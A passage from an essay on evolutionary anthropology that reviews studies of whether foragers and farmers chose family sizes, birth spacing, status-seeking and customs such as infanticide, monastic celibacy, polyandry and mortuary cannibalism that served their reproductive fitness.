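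The two results are compatible because they compare different things. Suppose two women both have a baby every four years, but one continues until she is 42 and has seven children, while the other becomes infertile at 30 and has four. The first will have more surviving children, but that doesn't show whether either woman would have had more survivors by giving birth every three years. Infertility of this kind was probably common. Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell write in *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history* that sexually transmitted diseases may have kept !Kung birth rates down after herders arrived in large numbers in the 1950s. Pennington (1992), in *Did Food Increase Fertility?*, also traces low !Kung fertility to contact with those herders, the Herero. If so, the small families resulted partly from disease rather than choice, and Pennington and Harpending's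 comparison can't settle whether !Kung women spaced their births well.

Blurton Jones later returned to the question with the Hadza, who average about six births. According to Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *Review of Demography and Evolutionary Ecology of Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, he listed the faults of the !Kung work and devised a remedy for each. He accounted for the child's age, the gaps before and after its birth, and lasting differences between mothers. The original kind of analysis and two newer ones all found that Hadza women spaced their births optimally, although they had rather more short gaps than predicted. Some of the short gaps came from poor data. Others may reflect the wishes of fathers, who gain from having the next baby sooner because they may not stay married to the same woman for long. This is probably the best evidence that any foragers were at the optimum, because Blurton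 Jones was applying an existing idea to a new people and had corrected the mistakes critics had found.

Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado studied 324 Ache women, who had about eight births each, far more than the !Kung. Even so, Blurton Jones and colleagues report that a much shorter interval between births would have left the most survivors, because closely spaced babies were only slightly more likely to die. Hill and Hurtado responded that short intervals must have other disadvantages. Their model was better at predicting age at first birth. Waiting lets a girl grow heavier, and heavier Ache women had babies at shorter intervals, but waiting also uses up fertile years. Ache women had their first baby at 17.5 on average, close to the predicted age, though they weighed less than the model predicted.

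### How many children would have been best?

Among farmers, the clearest match comes from the Dogon of Mali. Strassmann and Gillespie (2002) studied 167 Dogon women and concluded that 83 percent of them had a family size that gave the most children surviving to age ten. That figure must allow a range of sizes around the peak, since so many women could hardly all have had the same number of births. The match may not be typical, because Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found no other study in which the women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat smaller families.

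A much larger study of farmers found a different, more usual result. For *Quality-quantity tradeoff of human offspring under adverse environmental conditions*, Meij, van Bodegom and colleagues (2009) interviewed 2,461 women in a poor district of northern Ghana where birth control was almost absent. Most women there wanted as many children as possible. The last column of the table shows births multiplied by the share of children still alive.

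| Births | Women | Children still alive | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 92% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 344 | 83% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 253 | 69% | 5.5 |
| 11 | 58 | 56% | 6.2 |
| 13 | 12 | 48% | 6.2 |
| 15 | 7 | 40% | 6.0 |

The number of surviving children rises steeply with the number of births, then levels off after about eleven. Women over 45 had averaged 7.7 births, and a woman with eight had about 10 percent fewer surviving children than a woman with eleven. These are raw figures, and women with more births tend to be older, so their children have had longer to die. After adjusting for the mother's age, tribe and wealth, Meij and colleagues still found a plateau, at about seven surviving children. The women of this district seem to have had slightly fewer births than the optimum, but in this range the exact number made little difference to how many children survived.

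Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012), in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, found a much bigger gap. They combined surveys from 27 African countries, covering 163,827 births to 101,195 mothers. Each additional birth lowered every child's odds of reaching age five by 14 percent, but it can still leave a mother with more surviving children. If a mother of six has children with the average odds for Mali, where 3.6 survive for each one that dies, each child has a 78 percent chance and she can expect 4.7 survivors. A seventh birth lowers the chance to 76 percent but raises the expected number of survivors to 5.3. If the same pattern continues, survivors peak at 7.3 with 14 births, so a woman who stops at seven births has 27 percent fewer than the maximum.

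In their fuller calculation for Mali, Lawson and colleagues put the peak at about 14 births for tall, educated, rich women in towns and about 19 for short, uneducated, poor women in the countryside. National averages across the 27 countries ranged from 3.3 to 7.3 births, so even the highest average was nearly seven births below the lower peak. Taken literally, this shortfall is a larger loss than the 16 percent in the invented village of status-seekers.

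The figure is hard to take literally, though. Fewer than 5 percent of the mothers had more than ten births, so the peak lies beyond nearly all the data. To have 14 children between the ages of 18 and 42, a woman would need to give birth every 22 months, which her body might not allow. The surveys also left out mothers who had died in childbirth. They date from 2003 to 2008, when 18 percent of married women in the region used modern contraceptives, so contraception may explain some of the shortfall. The surveys do show that the risk to young children was too small to explain why women didn't have more of them, but not how many more a woman could have raised.

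### What the comparisons can hide

All these studies compare different women, and healthy women may have both more babies and more survivors. Suppose strong mothers have eight births and raise 75 percent of them, or six children, while weak mothers have four births and raise half, or two. If weak mothers had eight births, only 20 percent of the children would live, an average of 1.6 per mother. Every woman in this example has chosen well, but a researcher who pooled them would conclude that the weak mothers should have had twice as many births.

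Researchers have looked for this effect and found less of it than one might expect. When Lawson and colleagues adjusted for mothers' height, schooling, wealth and other circumstances, the estimated harm of each birth to child survival fell slightly, from 16 percent to 14, when hidden advantages should have made it rise. Meij and colleagues compared co-wives, who shared meals and childcare, in 388 Ghanaian households. Each additional child lowered the share surviving by 2.8 percentage points, slightly more than the 2.3 in the main analysis, although co-wives can still differ in health.

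Help from relatives can hide costs too. A grandmother may move in with a daughter who has had too many babies too quickly, and if she keeps them alive, the short spacing will look harmless. Infant deaths can have the opposite effect, making large families look more dangerous than they are, because parents who lose a baby often have another to replace it. Lawson and colleagues tried to remove this effect by excluding the influence of younger siblings, and still found that each birth lowered the odds of survival by 10 percent.

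A bigger omission is that these studies rarely count grandchildren. A couple with ten surviving children might have fewer grandchildren than a couple with six if the ten can't afford to marry. This seems to happen mainly where parents pass on land or animals. Among the Kipsigis, who farm and herd in Kenya, women with more births had more surviving children, so judging by survivors alone, they should have had larger families. But Borgerhoff Mulder's study (2000) found that brothers competed for the family's wealth, and men with many brothers had fewer children. Having many sisters did not have this effect. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* cites her work as evidence that the best family size may depend on wealth. No single family size was best for all Kipsigis, and we can't tell from the number of survivors whether they had too few children.

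Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder recount something close to an experiment in Ethiopia, where the government redistributed land to some rural families and not to others. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where sons still inherited land, but siblings made little difference where the government had provided it. Foragers have little to inherit, and !Kung people with more siblings had more children, probably because siblings help each other. Counting grandchildren is therefore unlikely to show that smaller families were better for the Ache, who were also foragers.

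Researchers can also keep adjusting a model until the behaviour looks optimal. If hunting brings in too few calories, they can give meat extra value for its fat and protein. If women have too few babies, they can assume a cost that nobody has measured. Some of these additions are surely right, since people do need protein and pregnancy does wear women down. But Hill and colleagues concede that nobody can show that an animal is not foraging optimally, because a prediction may fail due to some other assumption. They propose adding nutrients to a model only when this clearly improves its predictions. By that standard, unmeasured costs do not explain the gap among the Ache until someone measures them.

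### How much of this was choice?

Most of the people in these studies had natural fertility, meaning that couples did not stop once they reached a wanted number of children. Much of the spacing between births was physiological, because breastfeeding suppresses ovulation and women who are underfed or overworked conceive less easily. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think these mechanisms explain differences in family size before modern times better than any weighing of one child against another. The good spacing among the Hadza may therefore be better evidence that selection had adjusted women's bodies well than evidence of what they wanted. Likewise, Ghanaian women who wanted as many children as possible and had fewer than the best number can hardly have fallen short because of what they wanted.

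Wants did matter in decisions about nursing. Blurton Jones (2016), in *Inter-birth intervals*, quotes advice given to Ache women that a mother who had another baby too soon would not have enough milk for the older child, and that she must feed the older one. He thinks they managed to follow it, because the arrival of the next baby had no significant effect on whether an Ache child died. That complicates the finding that the Ache were below the optimum. If mothers avoided the births that would have killed a toddler, the records contain few such births, and researchers who use those records will underestimate how much closer spacing would increase child deaths.

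## Status and the number of children men left

Men who hunt to show off may be one case of a pattern that the anthropologist William Irons proposed in 1979. He suggested that in most human societies, people strive for whatever their culture counts as success, such as cattle, land or a reputation for courage, and that success usually makes them likely to have more children. People need not want descendants for the hypothesis to hold. It predicts that in societies without modern contraception, men who have more of what their neighbours admire will also have more surviving children.

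### Status and children in 33 societies

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) pooled 288 associations between status and reproduction from 46 studies. It counted four things as status: physical formidability (height, strength or a record as a warrior), hunting skill, wealth and political influence. The average correlation was 0.19 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.31). It hardly differed between the four kinds of status, as one would expect if Irons was right that each society has its own route to success.

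Squaring the correlation shows that status accounts for 3.6 percent of the variation in the number of children men left. If men in some society had five surviving children on average, with a standard deviation of three, a man whose status was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have about 0.6 more children than the average man. That difference is too small to predict how many children a particular man would have, but selection could produce large changes over hundreds of generations, provided that whatever raised the man's status passed to his children.

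The average also combines several measures of reproduction, some of which matter more for fitness than others. The table gives von Rueden and Jaeggi's estimates separately for societies that allow men to have several wives and societies that do not.

| Measure of reproduction | Several wives allowed | One wife only |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Number of wives or affairs, early marriage | 0.20 | 0.13 |
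| Survival of children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's youth, health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The number of surviving children is the measure closest to fitness. In societies that allow men several wives, status accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in that number. High-status men had more surviving children mostly because they fathered more, and only slightly because more of their children survived.

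Von Rueden and Jaeggi mainly asked whether status affected men's reproductive success less among foragers, many of whom own little and have no chiefs. If so, the desire for status might have done little for fitness until farming created wealth and rank.

| Way of life | Associations | Correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 64 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Gardeners with simple tools | 108 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
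| Farmers with ploughs or draught animals | 101 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Herders | 15 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. By the correlation standard, this supports Yudkowsky's claims about foragers and about farming. But the intervals are wide enough that the true figure could be 0.10 for foragers and 0.30 for farmers, and the study might well have missed the difference.

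The figure of 0.19 may be slightly too low, because von Rueden and Jaeggi usually entered a zero when a study reported a result only as not significant. A later and larger analysis found weaker results for men's bodies. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* (Lidborg, Cross and colleagues, 2022) pooled 96 studies of masculine traits such as strength, height, deep voices and testosterone. Only strength and muscularity consistently predicted both mating and reproduction. For all the traits together, the correlation with reproduction was 0.05 and not significant. Many of the men were students or came from other groups with few children, so this is only a loose check on the figure for foragers and farmers, but it is a reason not to assume that every trait that made a man formidable also brought him more children.

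Rank is much more strongly linked to mating success in other male primates than in men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi give a figure of 0.80 for other primates, on a statistical scale that can go above 1. This converts to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66, compared with 0.20 and 0.13 in the human figures for mating success. The primate figure can't be compared directly with human figures for reproduction as a whole, because it covers only mating success, and a male who mates often doesn't always father the young.

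### How status might lead to children

The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia forage and grow crops in the forest. *Why Do Men Seek Status?* (von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan, 2011) compared dominant Tsimane men, who would probably win a fight, with prestigious men, who have influence in the community. Both kinds of high-status men had more surviving children and more affairs than other men. Prestigious men's children were also less likely to die.

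High-status Tsimane men received no more food from neighbours than their peers did, but allies supported them and rivals deferred to them. The clearest route from prestige to more children was marriage, because prestigious men had wives who had started having babies younger, an advantage that dominant men did not have.

These results fit Irons's hypothesis, but they don't show that striving for status gave the men more children. In UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility*, von Rueden says that status isn't easy to change, since some people are born with a bigger body, more relatives or a charming personality. A man with many brothers may have both more influence and more help with his children, whether or not he strives for status. Having many children could also raise a man's status, because grown children and in-laws can back him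 in a dispute.

*Polygyny without wealth* (Chaudhary, Salali and colleagues, 2015), a study of BaYaka foragers in the forests of Congo, found that popularity mattered more than physique for having several wives. Ten of the 70 men had at some time had two or more wives at once. In the part of the sample with full records, these men had on average 1.3 more living children than other men of similar age. They were not significantly taller or stronger. The researchers also gave each adult in three camps three honey sticks to give away, and the men who had had several wives received more of them. One such man, his camp's spokesman, received 17 sticks, while the average man there received 4.5. Having extra in-laws in camp can't explain the gifts, because none of these men had more than one wife living in the same camp. But only five men who had had several wives took part in the game, so the finding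 rests on very few people.

It is also unclear how well the BaYaka represent foragers before farming. Their spokesmen deal with farmers, tourists and researchers, and tend to keep a larger share of the money and clothes these outsiders bring. Chaudhary and colleagues say the BaYaka may have copied marriage to several wives from neighbouring farmers. Contact with outsiders can also make such marriages less common, as von Rueden and Jaeggi attribute some of the monogamy among the foragers in their sample to Christianity. They add that status may have brought ancient foragers more children than it brings foragers today, if modern foragers are unusually equal because they live on poor land. So the correlation between status and number of children among ancient foragers could have been higher or lower than 0.18.

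### Warriors in three societies

War is a severe test of Irons's hypothesis because a man who seeks glory may die before he has any children. The best-known evidence that seeking glory in war leads to more children comes from the Yanomamö, who live in the forests of Venezuela and Brazil. In *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988), Chagnon compared Yanomamö men who had taken part in a killing with those who had not. A man who kills must go through a purification ceremony, after which people call him an *unokai*. In the 12 villages Chagnon studied, 44 percent of men aged 25 or over were *unokais*.

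| Age | Children, *unokais* | Children, other men | Wives, *unokais* | Wives, other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 25–30 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 31–40 | 2.83 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| Over 40 | 6.99 | 4.19 | 2.09 | 1.17 |

*Unokais* had 4.9 children each and other men 1.6, but *unokais* were much older. If other men had had the same mix of ages, they would have averaged 3.0, which cuts the *unokais'* advantage from three times to 1.6 times as many children. Nearly all of the remaining advantage seems to come from having more wives, because *unokais* over 40 had slightly fewer children per current wife than other men of that age. Chagnon thinks they got these wives partly by force and partly because families preferred them in arranged marriages. He ruled out large families as another explanation because the three largest descent groups contained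 49.4 percent of the population and 48.9 percent of the *unokais*.

His main critic, the anthropologist Brian Ferguson, argued that age and political office explain most of the difference, as Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* recounts. The oldest group in the table has no upper age limit, so the *unokais* in it may still have been older than the other men. Headmen usually have several wives, and every headman in the study was an *unokai*. If the villages had 12 headmen over 40, with 15 children each, the other *unokais* of that age would have averaged 5.5 children, and more than half of their advantage over other men would disappear. But if killing helps a man become headman, leaving out headmen understates the benefit of killing.

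Albert (1990), in *On Yanomami Warfare*, doubts that the Yanomami have a status of "killer" in Chagnon's sense. Chagnon's own description also gives some grounds for caution. Every man who shoots an arrow into a victim has to go through the ceremony, and fifteen men once went through it for a single victim. The label therefore covers men who took part in a killing, whether or not their own arrow was fatal.

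Chagnon's table also counts only living men, so it leaves out anyone who died trying to become an *unokai*. As a rough estimate, suppose men who avoid fighting all survive to have an average of 4.19 children, and men who die fighting leave one child each. Fighting would then lower a man's average number of children only if at least 47 percent of those who tried it died from it. That seems unlikely, because violence causes about 30 percent of adult men's deaths in the area, including deaths of men who avoided fighting. But even a 30 percent death rate would reduce the advantage of fighting from 2.8 children to one.

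Chagnon tried to answer this worry by looking at 15 recent killings, and judged that few if any of the victims were *unokais*. That test isn't quite right, because a man who dies before he has killed anyone is not an *unokai*. Nine of the 15 victims were men under 30, when many would have been starting to fight.

Stephen Beckerman and colleagues found no reproductive benefit from aggression among the Waorani of Ecuador, who also avenged killings by raiding. They gathered the family and raiding histories of 95 men, including some who had died, which reduces the problem of leaving dead warriors out of the sample. According to Penn State, more aggressive men had no more wives or children than milder men, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age. The researchers suggest that Yanomamö wars had peaceful intervals in which warriors could acquire wives and raise children.

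The Waorani result is evidence that some men fought more than was good for their fitness. But the causation could be reversed here too, because a man whose children had been killed by enemies had a motive to go on more raids. Going on a few raids may also have helped a man's fitness even if going on many did not. According to the University of Utah, Shane Macfarlan and colleagues later studied alliances between Waorani raiders, and Macfarlan argues that allies from outside a man's family could help him find a marriage partner.

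Among the Nyangatom, herders on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan, any reward for raiding comes late. Glowacki and Wrangham (2014), in *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, counted raids by 91 younger men over three years and found that those who raided more did not have more wives or children. But among 29 elders, the 11 whom other elders remembered as great raiders had more of both. Marriage customs may explain the delay. Marrying requires more than 30 cattle, and sometimes as many as 100. A young man usually has to give the animals he captures to his father or uncles, but he can claim cattle from them in return years later, when he wants to marry again.

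The evidence from the elders is weaker than it looks. Glowacki and Wrangham didn't know the elders' exact ages, and older elders would have had more time to marry and have children. The other elders may also have remembered the raids of rich men with many wives more easily. Among the younger men who raided, those whose fathers had several wives went on more raids, so family wealth might lead to both raiding and marriage. The evidence also leaves out men who died on raids before they could become elders.

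### Rulers and everyone else

A successful man in an early state could have far more children than a warrior could. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite Laura Betzig's comparison of reproductive success across many societies for the view that status brought men the most children in premodern states and empires. Kings, sultans and emperors there controlled access to large numbers of women. In mobile forager bands, by contrast, the number of children may vary little more among men than among women.

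These rulers are good evidence that power could bring a man many descendants after farming began, but they don't show that ambition gave men more children on average. Suppose a man would have three children if he stayed home. If he rebels, he has one chance in 500 of becoming king and having 200 children, and otherwise he dies childless. Rebelling would then leave him with an average of 0.4 children instead of three.

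Rulers are also too rare to have much effect on how unequal men are in their number of children. Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, compared records of 80,223 people in 90 societies with data on 49 other mammal species. Their index of inequality is zero when numbers of surviving offspring differ no more than expected by chance. Men were less unequal on this index than males in most other mammals, though still within the mammalian range. Where men may marry several women, usually either few do or most eventually do, and neither pattern makes men's lifetime numbers of children very unequal.

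Ross and colleagues found that reproductive inequality also varied little between foragers, gardeners, herders, farmers and people in market economies. They call it a paradox that reproductive inequality did not grow with inequality in wealth. Rich men often marry far fewer wives than their wealth would seem to allow. This may be because custom forbids more marriages, or because children need care and resources from both parents, so a father gains little by dividing his among many wives.

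If the rich got much richer but didn't have many more children, each additional unit of wealth must have brought fewer children than before. Imagine a forager camp where the best hunter has twice the average amount of meat and one more child than average, and a farming village where the biggest landowner has 20 times the average amount of land and also one more child than average. The correlation between wealth and children could be the same in both. But a farmer who pursued land as eagerly as his ancestors had pursued meat would be pursuing something that did much less for his fitness. Ross and colleagues lacked the individual wealth records needed to check this, so it remains a possibility. If it is right, farming weakened the fit between ambition and fitness in a way that would not show up in von Rueden and Jaeggi's correlations.

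Women also had something to gain or lose from status, since their numbers of surviving children varied nearly as much as men's in many of these societies. Yet anthropologists have studied women's status much less, so the evidence about status and fitness is mostly about men. *Status determinants, social incongruity and economic transition* notes that both of the main groups studying status among the Tsimane concentrated on men. Part of the reason was practical. Von Rueden told UC Santa Barbara that he found it hard to interview Tsimane women because they tend to be shy around unrelated men. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* describes competition for status among women as less overt but equally important.

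### Was the effort worth it?

Most of these studies measure how much status a man has, but the historical claim is also about how much he should have given up to get it. The data from the 33 societies don't rule out that men spent too long pursuing status, as every man did in the invented village. Von Rueden and Jaeggi report that even with modern contraception, richer men have slightly more children in several industrial countries, largely because poorer men are more often childless.

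Studies that count raids come closer to measuring effort, because men can choose to stay home. But the Waorani and Nyangatom results are too mixed to show whether men in general put too much effort into seeking status. War is also probably a poor guide to more peaceful ways of seeking it, such as hunting well or giving good advice.

Status is also relative, so men can cancel out one another's efforts to gain it. A Yanomamö man who refuses to fight may lose his wife to bolder men, and a village that does not avenge its dead invites further attacks. Each man might therefore do best for his own fitness by being ready to kill, even though nearly everyone would have more surviving relatives if all of them stopped. Tracking as best choice requires only that being ready to kill is best for each man's own fitness, because one man can't choose peace for everybody. One young Yanomamö man, who had trained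 as a nurse in the territorial capital, wanted nothing to do with raiding. In 1987 he told Chagnon that he had asked the governor to send his people laws and police so that they could stop living in fear of revenge.

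## Customs that appear to cost descendants

Some customs seem to routinely leave people with fewer descendants, such as killing a newborn, sending a boy to a monastery for life, or having three brothers marry one woman. In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued that harmful customs were common in small-scale societies, and that his colleagues too readily assumed that any long-lived custom must do some good. Adaptationists, who expect customs to serve the fitness of the people who follow them, think outside observers often overlook a benefit that makes up for the lost descendants. If Edgerton was right, many people made choices that were far from the best for their fitness long before industrialization.

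### Killing newborns

The Ache, the !Kung and the Ayoreo (a people of Bolivia and Paraguay who lived by foraging and some gardening) all killed some of their newborns. The parents lose one child each time, and the proposed benefit is that an older brother or sister survives. As an invented example, suppose a mother gives birth while still nursing a toddler. If she keeps both children, the toddler has a 50 percent chance of growing up and the baby has a 30 percent chance, so she can expect 0.8 survivors. If killing the baby raises the toddler's chance to 80 percent, she can still expect 0.8 survivors, and she can have her next baby sooner, which raises her fitness slightly.

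Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy, who recorded the histories of Ayoreo women, found that young mothers killed newborns more often than older mothers did. This fits the reasoning above, since a young woman has more fertile years left in which to replace a lost child. But young mothers were also less likely to have a settled husband, so age may not be the reason. Testing whether killing a newborn left a mother with more descendants would require comparing mothers who did so with mothers in the same position who kept their babies, and such pairs are hard to find.

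The calculation also assumes that the mother decided. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* disputes this because other people were present at the birth (men and women among the Ache, only women among the !Kung and Ayoreo). It argues that elders influenced the decision and wanted fewer people sharing the band's meat, chiefly by limiting the number of girls. If so, some mothers lost babies they would have done better to keep. One weakness of this argument is that the whole band gains from having fewer mouths to feed but only one family loses the child, so each elder would do best to spare his own granddaughters and press other families to kill theirs. Saving a toddler is the more convincing benefit, at least where births were close together.

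### Preventing births

Contraception or early abortion would have spared a mother the dangers of late pregnancy and birth, if she had a method that worked. The historian John Riddle argued in the 1990s that women in the ancient and medieval Mediterranean had effective herbs, but other historians doubt that recipes in old medical books are good evidence of this.

Records of births are better evidence. *Why Do Women Have More Children Than They Want?* (McAllister, Gurven and colleagues, 2012) studied the Tsimane, who hardly used modern contraceptives. Some Tsimane tried to prevent pregnancy with an untested cultivated plant of the bean family. Women also commonly injured themselves to bring on a miscarriage, and some parents killed newborns.

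Together, these methods, including infanticide, cut births by only about a fifth. Among couples who wanted no more children, 51 percent had another within three years, compared with 65 percent of couples who did want one. The true effect may be smaller, since couples who want no more children are often older and less fertile. In the villages near town and in the remote forest, births did not differ significantly between women who had reached their ideal number of children and other women.

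### How many children people wanted

McAllister and colleagues also asked 305 Tsimane women how many children it would be best to have to live well. The average answer was 4.6. At the birth rates of the time, a woman who lived through her fertile years would have 9.1 births.

Two things make this gap between what people wanted and what served their fitness look larger than it was. Many of the children died, so a woman with nine births had fewer than nine children to raise. Many of these women also already had contact with the market economy. Some lived near San Borja, a town of about 24,000 people, and others by a Catholic mission that had offered schooling, medicine and trade for more than 50 years. After adjustment for age and the number of children they already had, women near town wanted 3.7 children and women further away wanted 5.1.

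The better comparison is between the ideal number of children and the number of living children, among women aged 30 to 50. Women near town had 2.5 more living children than they wanted. In the less affected mission, forest and river villages, women had 0.7 to 1.2 more than they wanted, but their husbands wanted more living children than their wives had.

Women may overstate their ideal family size, because a mother of six may not like to say that four would have been better. But when McAllister and colleagues asked which women in the village were influential, people named mothers of large families, and most gave traditional reasons such as being a good mother or having many children. The wish for respect probably encouraged women to have larger families, even when they told an interviewer that they would live better with fewer children.

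Other peoples with little contraception gave very different answers. The Ghanaian women described earlier mostly wanted as many children as possible. In *Sociocultural factors influencing decision-making related to fertility among the Kanuri tribe*, most respondents in north-eastern Nigeria said the ideal number of children was 16. Half of them were men, most of whom had several wives, and one old man had lost nine of his 12 children.

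These answers matter to the historical claim because a woman who wants five children and has six owes part of her fitness to the lack of a good contraceptive. Her choices can look well matched to her fitness until she can get one. The Tsimane figures suggest that some women in remote villages already had more children than they wanted, though the gap was much smaller than the raw averages imply.

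### Sending a son to the monastery

Lifelong celibacy seems the most obvious way to give up descendants, yet many religions have required it. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1974 that it might benefit the celibate's parents. In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (2022), Micheletti, Ge and colleagues tested this idea among Tibetan farmers and herders in Gansu, western China. Until recently, parents there often sent a son to the monastery when he was seven to ten years old. They seldom sent the first-born, who generally inherited the household, and a son who became a monk inherited nothing.

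The survey covered 530 households with 268 living monks. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as men with no brothers. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other men. It seems that a monk leaves more of the family's animals and land to his brothers, who can marry sooner. In the same population, *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* found that older people with a monk in the household were less likely to die over seven years. Longer survival can do little for their fitness, though, once they have finished having children.

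Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, pointed out that 1.75 is too small, because if parents have two sons and one becomes a monk, the other needs twice the usual number of children to make up for him. They also objected to the result for grandfathers. Men with only one son rarely made him a monk, so the comparison group included many such men, who also differed from the monks' fathers in other ways.

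Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) replied with new calculations in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*. Among laymen with brothers, first-born men averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45, so parents give up less than half of their potential grandchildren when a younger son becomes a monk. First-born men with a single younger brother had 1.59 times as many children if that brother was a monk. By these figures, parents would average 1.53 grandchildren from two lay sons and 1.72 from a lay son and a monk.

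That gain is uncertain because the sample included men born as late as 2000, who were about 17 at the time of the survey, and younger brothers had had less time to have children. If younger brothers eventually averaged more than about 0.64 children and nothing else changed, parents would have lost grandchildren by sending one to a monastery. For grandfathers with at least two sons, the advantage of having a monk was 14 percent and no longer statistically significant, with a plausible range from 14 percent fewer grandchildren to 51 percent more. That range counts against a heavy loss, such as parents would suffer if the remaining sons gained nothing.

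Even on the favourable figures, the monk loses genetically. He gives up 0.45 children, while his brother gains 0.64, which by Hamilton's rule is worth only 0.32 to the monk. Their parents gain overall because they are equally related to both sons. The same conflict appears in Micheletti and colleagues' mathematical model, where celibacy can become fairly common if parents decide, but much less common if boys do. A seven-year-old is in no position to decide, so this custom is better evidence about parents' motives than about monks'.

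Any benefit to parents from a child's celibacy depends on having wealth to divide among heirs. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, compared 352 societies and found religious celibacy mainly where people had one spouse at a time and could inherit wealth, above all land. Foragers have little to inherit, so celibacy probably benefited parents only after farming and herding began, if it ever did.

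### Brothers who share a wife

Families elsewhere in the Tibetan world kept their land together by having brothers marry the same woman. Goldstein, in *When Brothers Share a Wife*, describes three brothers in Limi, in north-western Nepal, preparing for such a marriage. Beall and Goldstein (1981), in *Tibetan Fraternal Polyandry*, found that a larger share of the children died in these marriages than in monogamous ones, and that a man was less likely to pass on his genes. They concluded that the custom seemed to involve "substantial reproductive sacrifice".

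Suppose two brothers share a farm and a wife, and the farm supports six surviving children, or three for each brother. If they divide the farm and marry separately, they break even when half a farm supports three children and gain when it supports four. A second mother might well add more surviving children than a second field would, in which case sharing would leave the brothers with fewer children.

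McGinnis reviews several replies to Beall and Goldstein. Fernandez objected that one generation of data was too little. If two brothers in every generation divided the land, each great-grandson would have an eighth of the original farm, which might support nobody. Weigel and Taylor wanted evidence about the choices open to each man. This seems the most important objection, because a younger brother with no land of his own might have been unable to marry alone. If so, comparing him with men who did would exaggerate what he gave up. Consistent with this explanation, younger brothers usually start the break-up of shared marriages, and brothers are more likely to leave when an unexpected economic opportunity arises.

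Still, the measured result is a loss. The long-term gain is a conjecture, since nobody in this exchange showed that the brothers ended up with more descendants. The custom also left many women without husbands. In the Nepalese village of Sama, according to Šaffa and colleagues, 19 percent of the female population became nuns because they had so little chance of marrying.

### Eating the dead

The clearest case of harm is the Fore of the New Guinea highlands, who ate their dead relatives at mortuary feasts. *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru* describes several motives: love for the dead person, the wish to free the spirit, and a liking for the meat. But the feasts spread kuru, a fatal brain disease caused by a misfolded protein. Males over about six to eight years old took little part, so kuru killed mainly women and children.

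In some villages kuru killed 35 people in every thousand, according to *Kuru, the First Human Prion Disease*. Carleton Gajdusek, who studied the disease, calculated that 1,676 women were missing from a population of about 12,000. If the sexes would otherwise have been equal in number, about a quarter of the women were missing. Almost nobody born after 1954 caught kuru, because the Fore stopped the feasts in the 1950s, when outsiders took control of the area.

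No hidden benefit could plausibly make up for such a loss. But the feasts may have done little harm until the disease appeared, and mourners could not easily discover the connection because people fell ill years after a feast. *Kuru, the First Human Prion Disease* gives an average incubation of three to six years for males, and a maximum of 10 to 14. Natural selection favored resistance to the disease before the Fore gave up the feasts. *A gene–culture co-evolutionary perspective on the puzzle of human twinship* describes a protective gene variant that researchers found in people from the kuru region, but in none of the patients or unexposed populations they tested.

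So kuru is a mismatch that arose without modern technology, in which love for the dead led people to follow a mortuary practice that killed them. The disease was also local, and Whitfield, Pako and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural factors that affected the spatial and temporal epidemiology of kuru*, found that differences in mortuary practice explained much of where and when it spread.

### Tobacco and alcohol

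Drug use is usually explained as another case of a proxy going wrong, in which drugs "hijack" the brain and give pleasure without the food, sex or company that pleasure once signalled. *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’* challenges this view by asking why people regularly swallow bitter poisons with almost no nourishment. Plants make nicotine and cocaine to deter the animals that eat them. Plant-eating animals can't avoid all such toxins, so they limit the dose, and they may benefit from a small one.

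Nicotine's suggested benefit is that it kills intestinal worms. *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* accepts that smoking does far more harm than good in rich countries, where people live long and have few parasites, but argues that the balance may have been different for ancestors who had many worms and died younger. It proposes tests, such as treating people for worms and seeing whether they then use less tobacco. A drop in use would show that tobacco use responds to infection, but researchers would still need to count surviving children to learn whether users had been better off.

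Alcohol is harder to defend in this way. Ripe fruit ferments by itself, but people were brewing alcohol in much larger quantities thousands of years before industry. Heavy drinking could leave a man with fewer descendants through violence or neglect, though much of the damage comes late in life, as with sugar. Without figures on drinkers' children, any estimate of the loss is a guess.

### Why people copy harmful customs

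Hidden benefits can't explain why selection would leave people willing to copy a custom as harmful as the one that spread kuru. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have argued since the 1970s that selection acts on the general willingness to copy, which can increase fitness even when some of the copied customs are harmful.

McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, give a simple version. At any time one behaviour works and is worth B, and all others are worth nothing. A person can find the right behaviour by trial and error at a cost of C, which leaves B − C. Or she can copy an older person at no cost and get B only if that person's behaviour still works. If a share q of older people behave in a way that works, copying pays when

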